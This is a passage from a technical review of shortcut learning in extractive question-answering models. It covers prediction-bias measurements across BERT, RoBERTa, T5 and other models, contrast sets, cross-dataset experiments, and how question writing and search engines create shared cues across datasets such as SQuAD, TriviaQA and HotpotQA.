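All columns of the table except the last give prediction bias in percentage points. The last column gives the exact-match score on the worse group, averaged over the seven features.

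| Model | Average of seven features | Answer length | Question-word distance | Average without answer length | Score on the worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 4.0 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 3.5 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 81.7 |
| ELECTRA-base | 3.4 | 10.3 | 8.0 | 2.2 | 80.6 |
| T5-large | 3.0 | 12.5 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 83.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.8 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 85.4 |
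| T0 | 5.1 | 16.7 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 77.8 |
| Flan-T5-large | 2.3 | 13.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 84.1 |
| Human reference | 2.2 | 13.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 80.4 |

Larger models and models pre-trained on more data generally relied less on shortcuts. RoBERTa-base had a lower average reliance than BERT-base, and RoBERTa-large's was lower still. Scores on the worse group also rose, so the gaps did not shrink because the models did worse on easy questions.

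The separate effects are modest. Mikula and colleagues attribute a reduction of 1.2 points to model size, but they are comparing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large, which also had more pre-training data. Between the two RoBERTa models, which differ only in size, the reduction is 0.7 points. The team also chose the published thresholds to maximise BERT-base's gap. If they used the same thresholds for every model, as seems likely, BERT-base will look slightly worse than it should, because the search tends to select splits on which that model happened to do badly.

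The trend also doesn't hold for every feature. The prediction bias for matching named entities rose from 2.5 in BERT-base to 3.2 in RoBERTa-base. The team speculate that more pre-training data might make it easier for a model to treat question answering as a search for names. But with one training run per model and a difference of 0.7 points, chance is an equally plausible explanation.

Question-word distance is the clearest shortcut in these results. The five fine-tuned models had prediction biases of 4.7 to 8.6 points, with BERT-base the highest, compared with 0.3 for people. For answer position, every model's bias was zero. Only BERT-base and ELECTRA-base had a measurable bias for the position of the question's subject, and neither exceeded 1 point.

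T0 had the highest average prediction bias, even with answer length excluded. On question-word distance, though, its bias was 3.2 points, lower than that of any model fine-tuned on SQuAD. Its bias was much larger than BERT-base's on keyword similarity (5.7 points against 2.6), matching named entities (5.4 against 2.5) and shared words (4.3 against 1.0). Training on SQuAD may therefore increase reliance on question-word distance in particular, but T0 differs from the fine-tuned models in too many ways to be sure. Despite its larger bias, T0 also scored slightly higher than BERT-base on the worse group, which contains the harder questions.

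Flan-T5 came close to the human level on every feature except question-word distance, where it was 1.6 points higher. T5-large has the same design and size, so comparing the two suggests that training on many tasks reduced Flan-T5's reliance on these features. But the tasks included SQuAD, so Flan-T5 may also have learned how SQuAD's annotators mark answers. T0's results show that training on many tasks is not enough by itself.

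### The 2025 measurements and answer length

In 2025, Štefánik and colleagues measured shortcut reliance in ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them popular downloads from Hugging Face. They reported the gap as a percentage of the model's accuracy rather than in percentage points. In the worked example, the gap of 4.9 points is about 5.6% of a score of 88%. The same gap would be 8.2% of a score of 60%, so this scale makes weaker models look more reliant.

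The 2025 paper's average also covers five features instead of seven. It excludes answer position and the position of the question's subject because most of that paper's models showed no significant reliance on them. Leaving out these near-zero values raises the average. RoBERTa-large averaged 2.8 points in the 2024 paper and 3.93% in the 2025 one, but the 2024 values average 3.9 over the same five features. The higher 2025 figure is therefore not evidence that the newly trained copy relied more on shortcuts.

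On the 2025 scale, the ten models' average relative drops ranged from 3.61% for a large version of ELECTRA to 7.15% for BERT-base. The four base-size models averaged between 4.76% and 7.15%, and the five large models between 3.61% and 4.83%. This agrees with the earlier finding that larger models tend to rely less on these features, though the ten models may rank differently on other datasets.

Much of each average comes from answer length. For ELECTRA-large, the five relative drops are:

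| Feature | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|
| Answer length | 10.98 |
| Question-word distance | 4.96 |
| Matching named entities | 1.47 |
| Shared words | 0.41 |
| Keyword similarity | 0.21 |

Answer length accounts for about 61% of the total, and its share ranges from 42% to 65% across the ten models. It is also the only feature on which people have a large gap. In the 2024 results, the five models fine-tuned on SQuAD had prediction biases between 10.3 and 12.5 points, all below the 13.6 points for people. Mikula and colleagues concluded that most models rely on answer length about as much as people do.

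The 2025 paper gives no human reference, but the 2024 reference converts to a relative drop of roughly 15 to 16%. Of the ten models, only BERT-base, at 16.81%, was clearly above that. On this evidence, long answers reduce most models' performance no more than they reduce agreement between annotators.

The models may still prefer short answers. Annotators who understand a passage may differ over inessential words, while a model might miss a long answer because it learned that SQuAD's answers usually have only a few words. Both would lose the point under exact match. Repeating the measurement with F1 would help separate small differences in wording from completely wrong answers.

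The average without answer length is therefore a better overall measure of shortcut use. It is a drop of 1.8% for ELECTRA-large and 4.7% for BERT-base. These drops are much smaller than the published averages, but the relative difference between the models is larger. BERT-base's average is about twice ELECTRA-large's with answer length and about 2.7 times without it.

### Editing examples instead of sorting them

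Prediction bias compares different questions, so anything else that differs between the two groups can affect the gap. Another approach is to edit an example and compare the model's answers before and after. One version uses contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues proposed in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020). An expert makes a small change to a test example that usually changes the correct answer but keeps the superficial cues of the original. The bridge passage could become:

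> Edwin Pike, not Clara Voss, designed the bridge after a flood swept away the ferry landing.

The answer is now "Edwin Pike", but "Clara Voss" is still next to "designed", so the nearest-name rule gives the wrong answer. The rest of the passage is almost unchanged, so it is harder to blame the error on an unfamiliar topic or a longer text.

Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets, including Quoref, which tests whether a model can work out whom or what a word such as "he" refers to. The model they tested fell from 70.5 F1 on the original test to 55.4 on the edited examples. It got the original and all its edited versions right in only 29.9% of the sets. When team members answered a sample of examples that other members had edited, their score fell from 95.2 to 88.4. The edits made the examples somewhat harder for people too, so only part of the model's 15-point drop is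 evidence of a shortcut. The human reference serves the same purpose in measuring prediction bias.

Editing examples takes more work. For most of the ten datasets, each example took one to three minutes, so a thousand would take about 17 to 50 hours. The team recommends that a dataset's creators do the editing because they know best what the dataset should test. Measuring prediction bias requires only a program that computes the feature, with no new examples.

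A contrast set also doesn't show which shortcut the model used unless the editors record what they changed. They did this for DROP, a dataset that requires arithmetic and sorting. The model scored 47.3 F1 when they changed the order of events and 67.5 when they added a reasoning step, so the order of events was a particular weakness. Gardner and colleagues say that a contrast set can only expose a model's failures. A high score can't confirm that the model has learned the task, because the editors can't try every change. A prediction bias of zero can't confirm it either.

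*UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, sorts real training examples to screen possible cues, then generates edited examples only for the cues that pass. The screen checks whether the model makes the mistake that the cue would cause. For the word "amazing" in film reviews, it would compare how often the model calls negative reviews positive when they contain the word and when they don't.

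Prediction bias leaves that information out. On the sentence about the cousin, a model that followed the nearest-name rule would answer "Edwin Pike". The rule could not explain an answer of "the ferry landing", but exact match would give both answers zero. Recording whether each wrong answer is the one the shortcut predicts would strengthen the evidence without requiring new questions.

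## Testing whether different datasets teach the same shortcut

Testing a model on a second dataset may not reveal its reliance on a shortcut if the shortcut works there too. Researchers can check whether it works by applying it to the second dataset's questions and counting the right answers. To find out whether the second dataset also teaches the shortcut, they have to train a model on that dataset and measure how much the model relies on the shortcut.

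The two checks can give different results. In the earlier example, newspapers in two counties put the designer's name next to the verb, so the nearest-name rule works on both sets of passages. But if the second county's newspapers also print designers' names in capitals, a model trained on them may learn to rely on capitals and make little use of distance. In that case, only the first dataset would teach the nearest-name rule.

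### How often a cue works in each dataset

In *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) trained restricted models on five extractive datasets and counted the questions each model answered correctly. One model received the passage and only the question word, such as "who" or "when". Another received the passage without any question. A third received only the sentence of the passage most similar to the question. The team also trained a small, simple network on the full input to catch other easy patterns.

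| Dataset | Question word only (%) | No question (%) | Most similar sentence only (%) | Simple network (%) | At least one of the four (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 17.9 | 8.8 | 51.9 | 32.7 | 61.9 | 3.4 |
| HotpotQA | 26.8 | 18.2 | 56.5 | 45.1 | 74.5 | 6.9 |
| TriviaQA | 29.6 | 26.8 | 41.6 | 21.3 | 58.1 | 6.2 |
| NewsQA | 16.2 | 7.9 | 11.4 | 17.4 | 31.8 | 1.0 |
| Natural Questions | 47.5 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 38.7 | 64.8 | 23.2 |

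In every dataset except NewsQA, at least one restricted model could answer most of the questions. In those four datasets, a model given only the sentence most similar to the question answered 42% to 57% correctly. In Natural Questions, a model given no question still found the answer 38.5% of the time.

To keep the models from answering questions they had trained on, Wu and colleagues split each dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and had each model answer the questions in the other half. They trained the sentence model only on questions whose answers were in the sentence most similar to the question.

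The percentages therefore measure how well a trained model did with a restricted input, not how often a cue holds. Zhong, Wang and Xing (2022), in *MRCLens*, counted the latter directly and found that the sentence most similar to the question contains the answer for 80% of SQuAD's validation questions. The sentence model answered only 51.9% correctly. Part of the gap may come from different measures of similarity. Zhong and colleagues used shared words, weighted by rarity, while Wu and colleagues used a language model. The sentence model also has to pick the right words within the sentence, and it often fails to.

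The figures can also overstate a cue's strength. A model that sees only "who" from the question still reads the whole passage, so it can combine that word with a name's position or frequency. Wu and colleagues count an average of 153 words and punctuation marks per passage in Natural Questions and 599 in NewsQA, so a model that guesses among names has far fewer to choose from in Natural Questions.

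Each model also learned from the dataset it was tested on. The question-word models for TriviaQA and HotpotQA have similar scores, 29.6% and 26.8%, but may have learned different rules. Testing one restricted model on other datasets is more informative. Wu and colleagues took the models they had trained on Natural Questions and tested them on six other datasets, which cover subjects such as biomedicine, school textbooks and film plots.

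The question-word model got 47.5% on Natural Questions but only 5.7% to 12.7% on five of the six, so what it had learned about "who" and "when" was mostly specific to Natural Questions. The sentence model got 14.6% to 25.9% on the same five, where an ordinary BERT trained on Natural Questions with the full input got only 19.1% to 34.9%. The sentence model therefore scored between half and about three-quarters as high as the full-input model, which suggests that many datasets share the cue of matching the question to a sentence.

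On the sixth dataset, RelationExtraction, the sentence model scored 57.6% and the ordinary BERT 63.7%. This dataset seems to share even more, but its passages average only 30 words, so the most similar sentence is probably often the entire passage, and the restriction removes almost nothing.

Testing a fixed rule on each dataset avoids the uncertainty about what a model has learned. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, wrote a rule that answers a "who" question with the first person named in the passage, a "when" question with the first date, and a "where" question with the first place. The rule scored 35.9 F1 on Natural Questions, 30.0 on the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, 25.2 on TriviaQA and 11.3 on NewsQA. Natural Questions also ranks first and NewsQA last in Wu and colleagues' question-word results.

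These scores also need some caution because the rule probably gets credit for some unanswerable questions by returning nothing when the passage has no suitable name. All the datasets in Sen and Saffari's study include such questions. An even simpler rule, which always returns the first person in the passage, scored 26.7 on SQuAD. It probably could not have done so well unless many of those points came from unanswerable questions.

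### Multi-hop questions that need only one paragraph

The sentence model's high score on HotpotQA is surprising because the dataset's creators asked for multi-hop questions, which here means questions that require two paragraphs. Wu and colleagues' ordinary BERT, trained on the full input, got 55.5% of the validation questions right, slightly less than the sentence model's 56.5% on the training questions. The comparison is rough because the validation questions may be harder, but many HotpotQA questions evidently do not need two paragraphs.

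In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested whether HotpotQA questions require combining paragraphs, using a version of BERT that could not do so. Each question comes with ten paragraphs, of which two are meant to be necessary and eight are distractors. The model processed each paragraph separately and returned the answer from the paragraph it ranked most likely to contain one. It scored 67.1 F1, compared with 69.8 for the best system on the public leaderboard at the time.

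The team then looked at 100 of HotpotQA's "bridge" questions, in which one paragraph identifies something that the other describes:

| What the question needs | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Both paragraphs | 27 |
| One paragraph, because the distractors are too weak | 35 |
| One paragraph, because part of the question is redundant | 26 |
| One paragraph, because the question asks for a single fact | 8 |
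| Unclear, because the answer is wrong or ambiguous | 4 |

One question with weak distractors asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Answering it should require finding out who played the part, but only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so a model can skip that step. This is a type-matching shortcut like those that work in SQuAD, and it would fail if a distractor described another actress who became an ambassador. When Min and colleagues cut each question to five words, starting from the question word, their model still scored 52.1 F1.

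People can also answer many bridge questions without one of the two necessary paragraphs. On 200 of these questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.1 with one of the necessary ones removed. A model that uses one paragraph is therefore not necessarily reading badly, but its score is weak evidence of whether it can connect two facts. HotpotQA also has questions that compare two things, such as which of two writers was born first. On those that clearly needed both paragraphs, the single-paragraph model did no better than chance.

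These experiments show that a model can answer without connecting paragraphs, but a model that sees all ten might still connect them. In *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) estimated how much ordinary models connect paragraphs. For each question, they removed one of the two necessary paragraphs and recorded the model's answer and confidence, then put it back and repeated the test with the other removed. If the more confident of the two answers was right, the model had not needed to see both paragraphs together.

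XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on the original questions. Only 17.5 of those points depended on having both paragraphs at once, about the same as for a much simpler model from before BERT. XLNet's higher overall score came almost entirely from questions it could answer without connecting information across the paragraphs.

As a check, Trivedi and colleagues applied the procedure to a model that could read only one paragraph at a time. Its scores with and without the removals were nearly identical, as expected. But the method can wrongly indicate that a model relies on a shortcut. XLNet may have learned the missing fact in pre-training and correctly combine it with the remaining paragraph. It may also use both paragraphs when they are available and rely on one only when the other is missing.

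### Training on other datasets and measuring on SQuAD

Trivedi and colleagues studied models trained on the dataset being tested. Mikula and colleagues examined whether different datasets teach the same shortcuts. They trained copies of RoBERTa-large on different datasets and measured each copy's prediction bias on SQuAD's validation questions, using the same features and thresholds throughout.

For every feature on which the SQuAD-trained model was biased, at least one model trained on another dataset was too. The TriviaQA-trained model had a larger gap than the SQuAD-trained model on all of these features. Only the model trained on AdversarialQA, whose questions were required to make a SQuAD-trained model answer incorrectly, had smaller gaps than the SQuAD-trained model on every feature where the latter exceeded the human reference.

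Štefánik and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with more datasets, again using RoBERTa-large. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcuts are unavailable. The last column repeats the share of each dataset's questions that at least one of Wu and colleagues' restricted models answered.

| Training dataset | Average relative drop (%) | Answered by at least one restricted model (%) |
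|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 | Not measured |
| NewsQA | 3.09 | 31.8 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 | 61.9 |
| Natural Questions | 3.22 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 | 58.1 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 | Not measured |

The differences among the first four datasets are too small to interpret. The same paper reports an average drop of 3.17% for a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa-large in one place and 3.93% in another, and this unexplained discrepancy is larger than any difference among those four training sets. The lower figure may average all seven of Mikula and colleagues' features and the higher one only five.

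An average can also hide which shortcuts a model uses. Štefánik and colleagues report that the model trained on AdversarialQA relied significantly on three of the seven features, while the model trained on NewsQA relied significantly on four.

The last two columns show no clear relation. NewsQA has about half as many easily answered questions as SQuAD, but its model has almost the same drop. TriviaQA has slightly fewer than SQuAD, but its model's drop is nearly five times as large. This could mean that models do not learn cues in proportion to how often those cues work. But Wu and colleagues' restricted inputs do not closely match the features in the 2025 study, so the columns may measure different things.

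### The problem with testing only on SQuAD

Both studies tested every model on SQuAD questions held out from training. These questions were similar in style to the SQuAD-trained model's training data, but not to that of most other models. Models trained on other datasets usually get fewer SQuAD questions right, and lower accuracy can widen a gap without any increase in reliance on the shortcut.

For example, suppose a strong model correctly answers 90% of the questions where a shortcut works and 85% of those where it doesn't. Its odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 in the first group and about 5.7 to 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 1.6. If a weaker model has the same odds ratio and gets 60% of the first group right, it will get about 49% of the second group right. The gap between the groups is then 5 points for the strong model and 11 for the weaker one, even though their odds ratios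 are equal.

The 2025 study's relative scale exaggerates this further, because it divides the gap by the model's accuracy. If the TriviaQA-trained model got 50% of the easier questions right, its 15.28% drop would be about 7.6 percentage points. The SQuAD-trained model's 3.17% drop, at 88% accuracy, would be about 2.8 points. The difference between the models would then be less than threefold instead of nearly fivefold, but still substantial. Mikula and colleagues, who measured in percentage points, also found larger gaps for TriviaQA.

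The unfamiliar material could account for some of the rest. TriviaQA's answers average two words in Sen and Saffari's count, compared with three in SQuAD and four in Natural Questions. A model trained on TriviaQA has had less practice marking long answers, so it will probably do worse on SQuAD's long answers. That would widen the gap for answer length, which already makes up much of the average for SQuAD-trained models. Learning that answers are short is a kind of shortcut, but a different one from picking the name nearest to the question's words. Separate figures for each feature would be more useful here than the average.

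AdversarialQA has the opposite advantage. Its passages are paragraphs from Wikipedia, like SQuAD's, so its model's smaller gaps may partly reflect familiar text.

Testing on SQuAD can also make the other models look better than they are. Mikula and colleagues chose thresholds that suit SQuAD-trained models, and they acknowledge that other models might show larger gaps with different thresholds. More importantly, the features came mostly from research on SQuAD. A model could depend on a cue in its own training data that nobody looked for because SQuAD doesn't have it.

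Natural Questions is a likely case. More than a third of its questions can be answered from the passage alone, so a model trained on it might learn to pick a prominent name and largely ignore the question. None of the seven features measures this shortcut directly. The Natural Questions model's drop of 3.22% could therefore be accurate for the cues those features cover but not reflect the model's main shortcut.

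Sen and Saffari found a cue like this in the version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions. They negated the questions in five test sets, so that "Who was the Norse leader?" became "Who wasn't the Norse leader?", and checked whether the model trained on each dataset still gave its original answer. Four of the models gave it 48% to 94% as often as before. The SQuAD model gave it less than 3% as often, probably because it had learned that negative words mean "no answer", not because it understood negation. In its training data, 85% of questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" had no answer, compared with 6% to 48% in the other datasets. A study that tested only for cues known from TriviaQA would have missed this one.

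TriviaQA may have its own cue, the place in a long document where the answer tends to appear. When Sen and Saffari shuffled the sentences in each test passage, the TriviaQA model lost 20 F1 points and the SQuAD model only 5. But shuffling a passage of more than 700 words also separates pronouns from the names they refer to, so the drop could come from losing information that a good reader would use.

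The evidence is reasonably good that other datasets teach some of the same shortcuts as SQuAD, because the same gaps appear after training on several of them. It doesn't establish that TriviaQA and SearchQA teach those shortcuts five times as strongly, or that NewsQA and Natural Questions teach as few shortcuts overall as SQuAD.

### Crossing training sets with test sets

Testing every model on every dataset could help distinguish between these explanations. Min and colleagues did this on a small scale with HotpotQA. They replaced the original distractors with paragraphs that misled their single-paragraph model, then trained and tested the model on both versions.

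| Training distractors | F1 with original distractors | F1 with misleading distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.1 | 46.8 |
| Misleading | 59.1 | 60.1 |

The model trained on the original distractors scores 8 points higher than the retrained model on the original test, but 13 points lower on the misleading test. The questions and the type of model are the same, so the difference comes from what the models learned from each set of distractors. The retrained model still couldn't combine paragraphs, so it must have found another way to answer from a single paragraph.

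Sen and Saffari ran a larger crossed experiment with BERT and five datasets. One was QuAC, in which one worker asks another a series of questions about a Wikipedia article. The table gives F1 scores.

| Trained on | SQuAD | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | QuAC | NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 75.6 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| TriviaQA | 49.8 | 58.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 | 10.5 |
| Natural Questions | 53.5 | 46.3 | 73.5 | 21.6 | 24.7 |
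| QuAC | 39.4 | 33.1 | 33.8 | 33.3 | 13.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.1 | 38.4 | 41.7 | 20.4 | 60.1 |

On each test set, the model trained on that dataset scored highest. Sen and Saffari conclude that SQuAD is an easier test than QuAC, since models trained on other datasets scored up to 53.5 on SQuAD but no more than 21.6 on QuAC. But a model can score about 50 on this version of SQuAD by always responding "no answer", so those models' scores of 49.8, 52.1 and 53.5 may reflect very little transferred skill.

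The researchers also counted how many of the five models answered each question correctly, and compared this with the share of the question's words that occurred in the passage. When the overlap was high, more models were right on questions that had an answer, but fewer were right on questions that had none, because more of them returned an answer anyway. If overlap only made passages easier to understand, it should not have caused these errors. The models seem to have treated overlap as a sign that an answer was present, even though they were trained on different datasets.

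Overlap could also make unanswerable questions harder for people, and the study has no human results to rule this out. Because the study counts the models together, it doesn't show which training sets taught the shortcut. To find out, researchers would need to split the questions in each test set by overlap and report every model's scores on both groups.

The full design would do this for each known shortcut. The example below uses question-word distance as the shortcut and SQuAD and TriviaQA as the datasets. Its numbers are invented to show what two explanations would predict.

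| Trained on | Tested on | Gap if unfamiliar text is the cause | Gap if TriviaQA teaches the shortcut more strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | SQuAD | 3 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | SQuAD | 12 | 12 |
| SQuAD | TriviaQA | 12 | 3 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 3 | 12 |

Mikula et al. and Štefánik et al. measured only the combinations in the first two rows, where both explanations predict the same gaps. Measuring the combinations in the last two rows would distinguish the explanations. The results would probably fall between the two predictions, since TriviaQA could teach a shortcut more strongly and also leave a model trained on it unprepared for SQuAD's text.

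Researchers would also have to match the models on accuracy. They could reduce the number of questions used to train the SQuAD model until it scored no better on SQuAD than the TriviaQA model. But a model trained on fewer questions may rely on different cues from the fully trained one. Comparing odds, as in the earlier example, avoids retraining but assumes that a shortcut changes the odds by the same ratio at every level of accuracy. The result would be more convincing if both methods gave the same ranking of training sets.

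Six datasets with five training runs each would need 30 models and 180 combinations of model and test set. Štefánik and colleagues trained each of their models in under 24 hours on a single graphics processor, so one machine could train all 30 in at most 30 days.

Finding enough test questions may be harder. Only about 16% of SQuAD's validation questions have answers more than seven words from the nearest question word. The version of NewsQA that Wu and colleagues used has 4,212 validation questions, so a similar split would leave about 660 in the smaller group, fewer than the 800 that Mikula and colleagues draw for each sample. Researchers would have to accept wider intervals or set aside some training questions for testing. They would also need several people to answer each test set, to estimate how much harder one group is than the other for human readers.

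Even a complete set of combinations could not show that a dataset was the source of a shortcut, because all the models start from the same pre-trained RoBERTa, which may already favour text near the question's words. For each dataset, the study would need a control model trained on a version in which the shortcut works no more often than it fails. If the control had the same gap as the ordinary model, the shortcut would not have come from the dataset.

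## Why separately built datasets share shortcuts

Models trained on different datasets show some of the same weaknesses, even though different teams built the datasets from different texts. This is partly because of how people collect questions and passages, and partly because of which rules a model learns most easily. A cause can explain shared shortcuts only if it affects several datasets in the same way.

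### Writing questions with the passage in view

Someone who writes a question while looking at a passage tends to reuse its words. A question writer who has just read "Clara Voss designed the bridge" will probably ask who designed it, not who drew up the plans. If the reused words come from the sentence that contains the answer, rules like "pick the name nearest to those words" will work.

Asking question writers to use their own words doesn't fully prevent them from reusing the passage's wording. SQuAD gave this instruction. *SelQA* (2016) did too, but added a step in which annotators paraphrased each question, because some reuse was still expected. The amount of reuse depends largely on how a question is worded rather than what it asks. For *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), annotators tried to rewrite SQuAD questions that shared few words with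 the passage so that they shared many but kept their meaning, and succeeded for more than 90% of them.

NewsQA provides a partial test, because its question writers saw only a headline and summary points. Trischler and colleagues compared it with SQuAD using a simple word-matching method, which scores each sentence in a text by the words it shares with the question, giving rarer words more weight, and picks the highest-scoring sentence. That sentence contained the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD's questions but only 35.4% of NewsQA's. NewsQA's articles are longer and give the method more sentences to choose from, so the team also joined neighbouring SQuAD passages into texts of about 40 sentences. The method still found the sentence containing the answer 71.0% of the time.

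The difference looks smaller when people judge the questions. The team labelled 1,000 questions from each dataset by the kind of reasoning needed to answer them. The largest category in both was questions that needed only word matching, at 39.8% in SQuAD and 32.7% in NewsQA. These figures may be closer together because the labellers put any question that fitted two categories in the harder one. A question can count as a paraphrase and still share enough words with the right sentence to identify it.

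NewsQA also differs in using news articles instead of Wikipedia, and its creators rejected questions that repeated too much of the summary. A cleaner test would use one set of articles and show the full text to half of the writers and the summary to the other half. If both groups' questions were equally easy to match to the articles, seeing the full text would not be the cause.

TriviaQA's questions were also written before they were paired with passages. Joshi and colleagues compared 100 of them with their Wikipedia evidence. In 41%, the question and the sentence containing the answer corresponded mainly through synonyms, and in 69% they had different grammatical structures. They found more of both kinds of variation than in SQuAD, as we would expect if seeing the passage encourages question writers to copy its wording.

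Natural Questions shows that this can't be the whole explanation. People typed its questions into Google before anyone had chosen a passage, yet a model by Wu and colleagues that saw only the sentence most similar to the question did about as well there as on SQuAD.

Questions written by a model instead of people also tend to reuse the passage's words. *Can Question Generation Debias Question Answering Models?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2021) found that neural question generators strongly favour questions that share many words with the passage, and that BERT scored lower on SQuAD questions with little overlap. Training on generated questions could therefore make models rely more on word overlap, although the paper also presents a method for generating questions with less of it.

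### Example questions and individual writers

Crowdworkers usually see a few example questions before they start. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, tested whether workers copy the form of these examples. They obtained the instructions for 14 benchmarks, which contained 8.4 examples on average. For each benchmark, they looked for phrases of two or more words that recurred in the examples, merged similar phrases and kept the most frequent pattern. They counted how many of the collected questions contained that pattern.

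On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected questions. Of the 14 datasets, only HotpotQA is also one of the seven extractive datasets described earlier. Seven of its eight examples and 54% of its questions had "which" or "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did".

These percentages don't prove that the examples caused the pattern, because many English questions have these forms anyway. In MultiRC, a reading test, only one of seven examples had "what" followed by such a verb, but about 40% of the collected questions did. Parmar and colleagues argue that the pattern isn't a coincidence, because benchmarks for similar tasks have different patterns. They contrast HotpotQA with QASC, which also requires combining facts. But QASC's pattern is "what" plus a verb, and every question that fits it also fits their definition of HotpotQA's pattern.

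Their small experiment is better evidence. They asked graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. In the task about how long events last, 68% of the questions written with examples contained "how long", compared with 38% of those written without. In the task about whom or what a word refers to, 32% of the questions written with examples contained "what is the name", compared with 8% of those written without. Ten students wrote five questions per task, so each percentage comes from at most 50 questions, but the differences are large.

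An opening like "what is the name" narrows the search to names but doesn't identify the answer. On Quoref, the extractive dataset this task comes from, T5-base trained on questions with and without the pattern scored 86.7 F1 on those with it and 73.1 on the rest. T5-large scored 92.1 and 81.1. Parmar and colleagues give no human scores, so they can't rule out that the questions without the pattern are harder for people too.

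The gap also shrank with model size when the training data contained only questions with the pattern. Across the six benchmarks used to test both sizes of T5, it averaged 8.6 points for the base model and 4.4 for the large one.

Individual writers have habits too, and a few workers often write most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied this in three non-extractive datasets: the multiple-choice tests OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

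BERT's accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI when its input identified each example's writer. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but chance could explain that gain. BERT could often identify the writer from the text alone. For OpenBookQA's most productive writer, who wrote 24% of the examples, it did so with an F1 score of 0.8.

Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by writers whose work it had not seen in training. For five small groups of OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size, though each test had only about 45 to 130 questions. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, accuracy fell for only about half of the groups.

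Writers absent from the training data might just write harder questions. To check this, the team held out each dataset's five most productive writers in turn, then moved 10% to 30% of the writer's questions into the training data without increasing its total size. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so the model had lacked practice with that writer's style. Accuracy barely changed on MNLI, which has far more examples and writers.

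Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test questions. *QuALITY* (2021), a multiple-choice dataset about long texts, largely does this.

Both studies explain differences between datasets better than similarities. A model that has learned one group's habits should do worse on questions written by another group, so testing it on a second dataset would reveal the problem. Two datasets could share shortcuts if their instructions gave similar examples or if some of the same workers wrote questions for both, but neither study tested for that.

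### Wikipedia, short answers and search engines

Five of the seven extractive datasets take some or all of their passages from Wikipedia, so a habit of Wikipedia's writers can affect all five. For example, encyclopedia articles usually open by saying what their subject is and why it matters, which would put many answers near the start.

Wikipedia's article openings are a plausible but untested explanation for the answer-position cue. They can account for only part of it, because SQuAD's passages are paragraphs from throughout an article. If questions about news stories or novels had answers in the first sentence just as often, Wikipedia would not be the cause.

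The answers are also similar. Joshi and colleagues found that 92.85% of a sample of 200 TriviaQA answers were titles of Wikipedia articles. Of those titles, 32% named people, 23% places and 5% organisations, though the rest included ordinary words such as "soup". About 89% of the questions also indicated the type of answer, either broadly ("who") or precisely ("which politician"). Dunn and colleagues kept only SearchQA questions with answers of up to three words, and the average answer is about one and a half words long.

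If a question asks for a politician and the passage names only one, a model can answer without reading further. *The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (2017) argues that earlier question-answering datasets favour questions answerable from a small stretch of text. It suggests that the cause may be writing questions about a given document, or using a search engine to find documents that explicitly answer a question.

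NewsQA has more varied answers. About 28% are people, places and other named entities, 22% are common noun phrases, and 18% are clauses. This fits Sen and Saffari's finding that picking the first suitable name, date or place worked worst on NewsQA, though NewsQA's longer passages would also make that rule less accurate.

Search engines can bias a dataset toward passages that share words with the question before anyone labels an answer. *PolQA* (2022), which introduces a Polish dataset, describes this problem for keyword search. If a passage answers the question but shares no words with it, the search will not find the passage, and the annotators will never see it. Many datasets start with this kind of automatic search.

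For TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues searched with only the question so that the answer would not bias the results. Dunn and colleagues suspected that the snippets Google returned for a *Jeopardy!* clue might contain information about the clue itself. To test this, they used a rule that ignores the clue and returns the most distinctive word in the snippets (frequent there but rare elsewhere).

The rule doesn't use the clue and works only for one-word answers. For those answers in the test set, it picked the right word from roughly 1,850 words of snippets 12.7% of the time, and the answer was among its top five words 49.0% of the time. A trained model given the clue got 41.3% right.

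It is less clear how much search engines favour pages with the question's words near the answer. Google and Bing don't publish their ranking methods and may not need exact matches. TriviaQA's documents average 2,895 words, so a page can contain all of the question's words without having them near the answer. This may be why its answer sentences differ so much from its questions. SearchQA's snippets average only 37 words, so any matched words are close to an answer in the same snippet. Researchers could isolate the effect of search by having people find passages for the same questions by hand and comparing the word overlap.

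### Cues that belong to ordinary language

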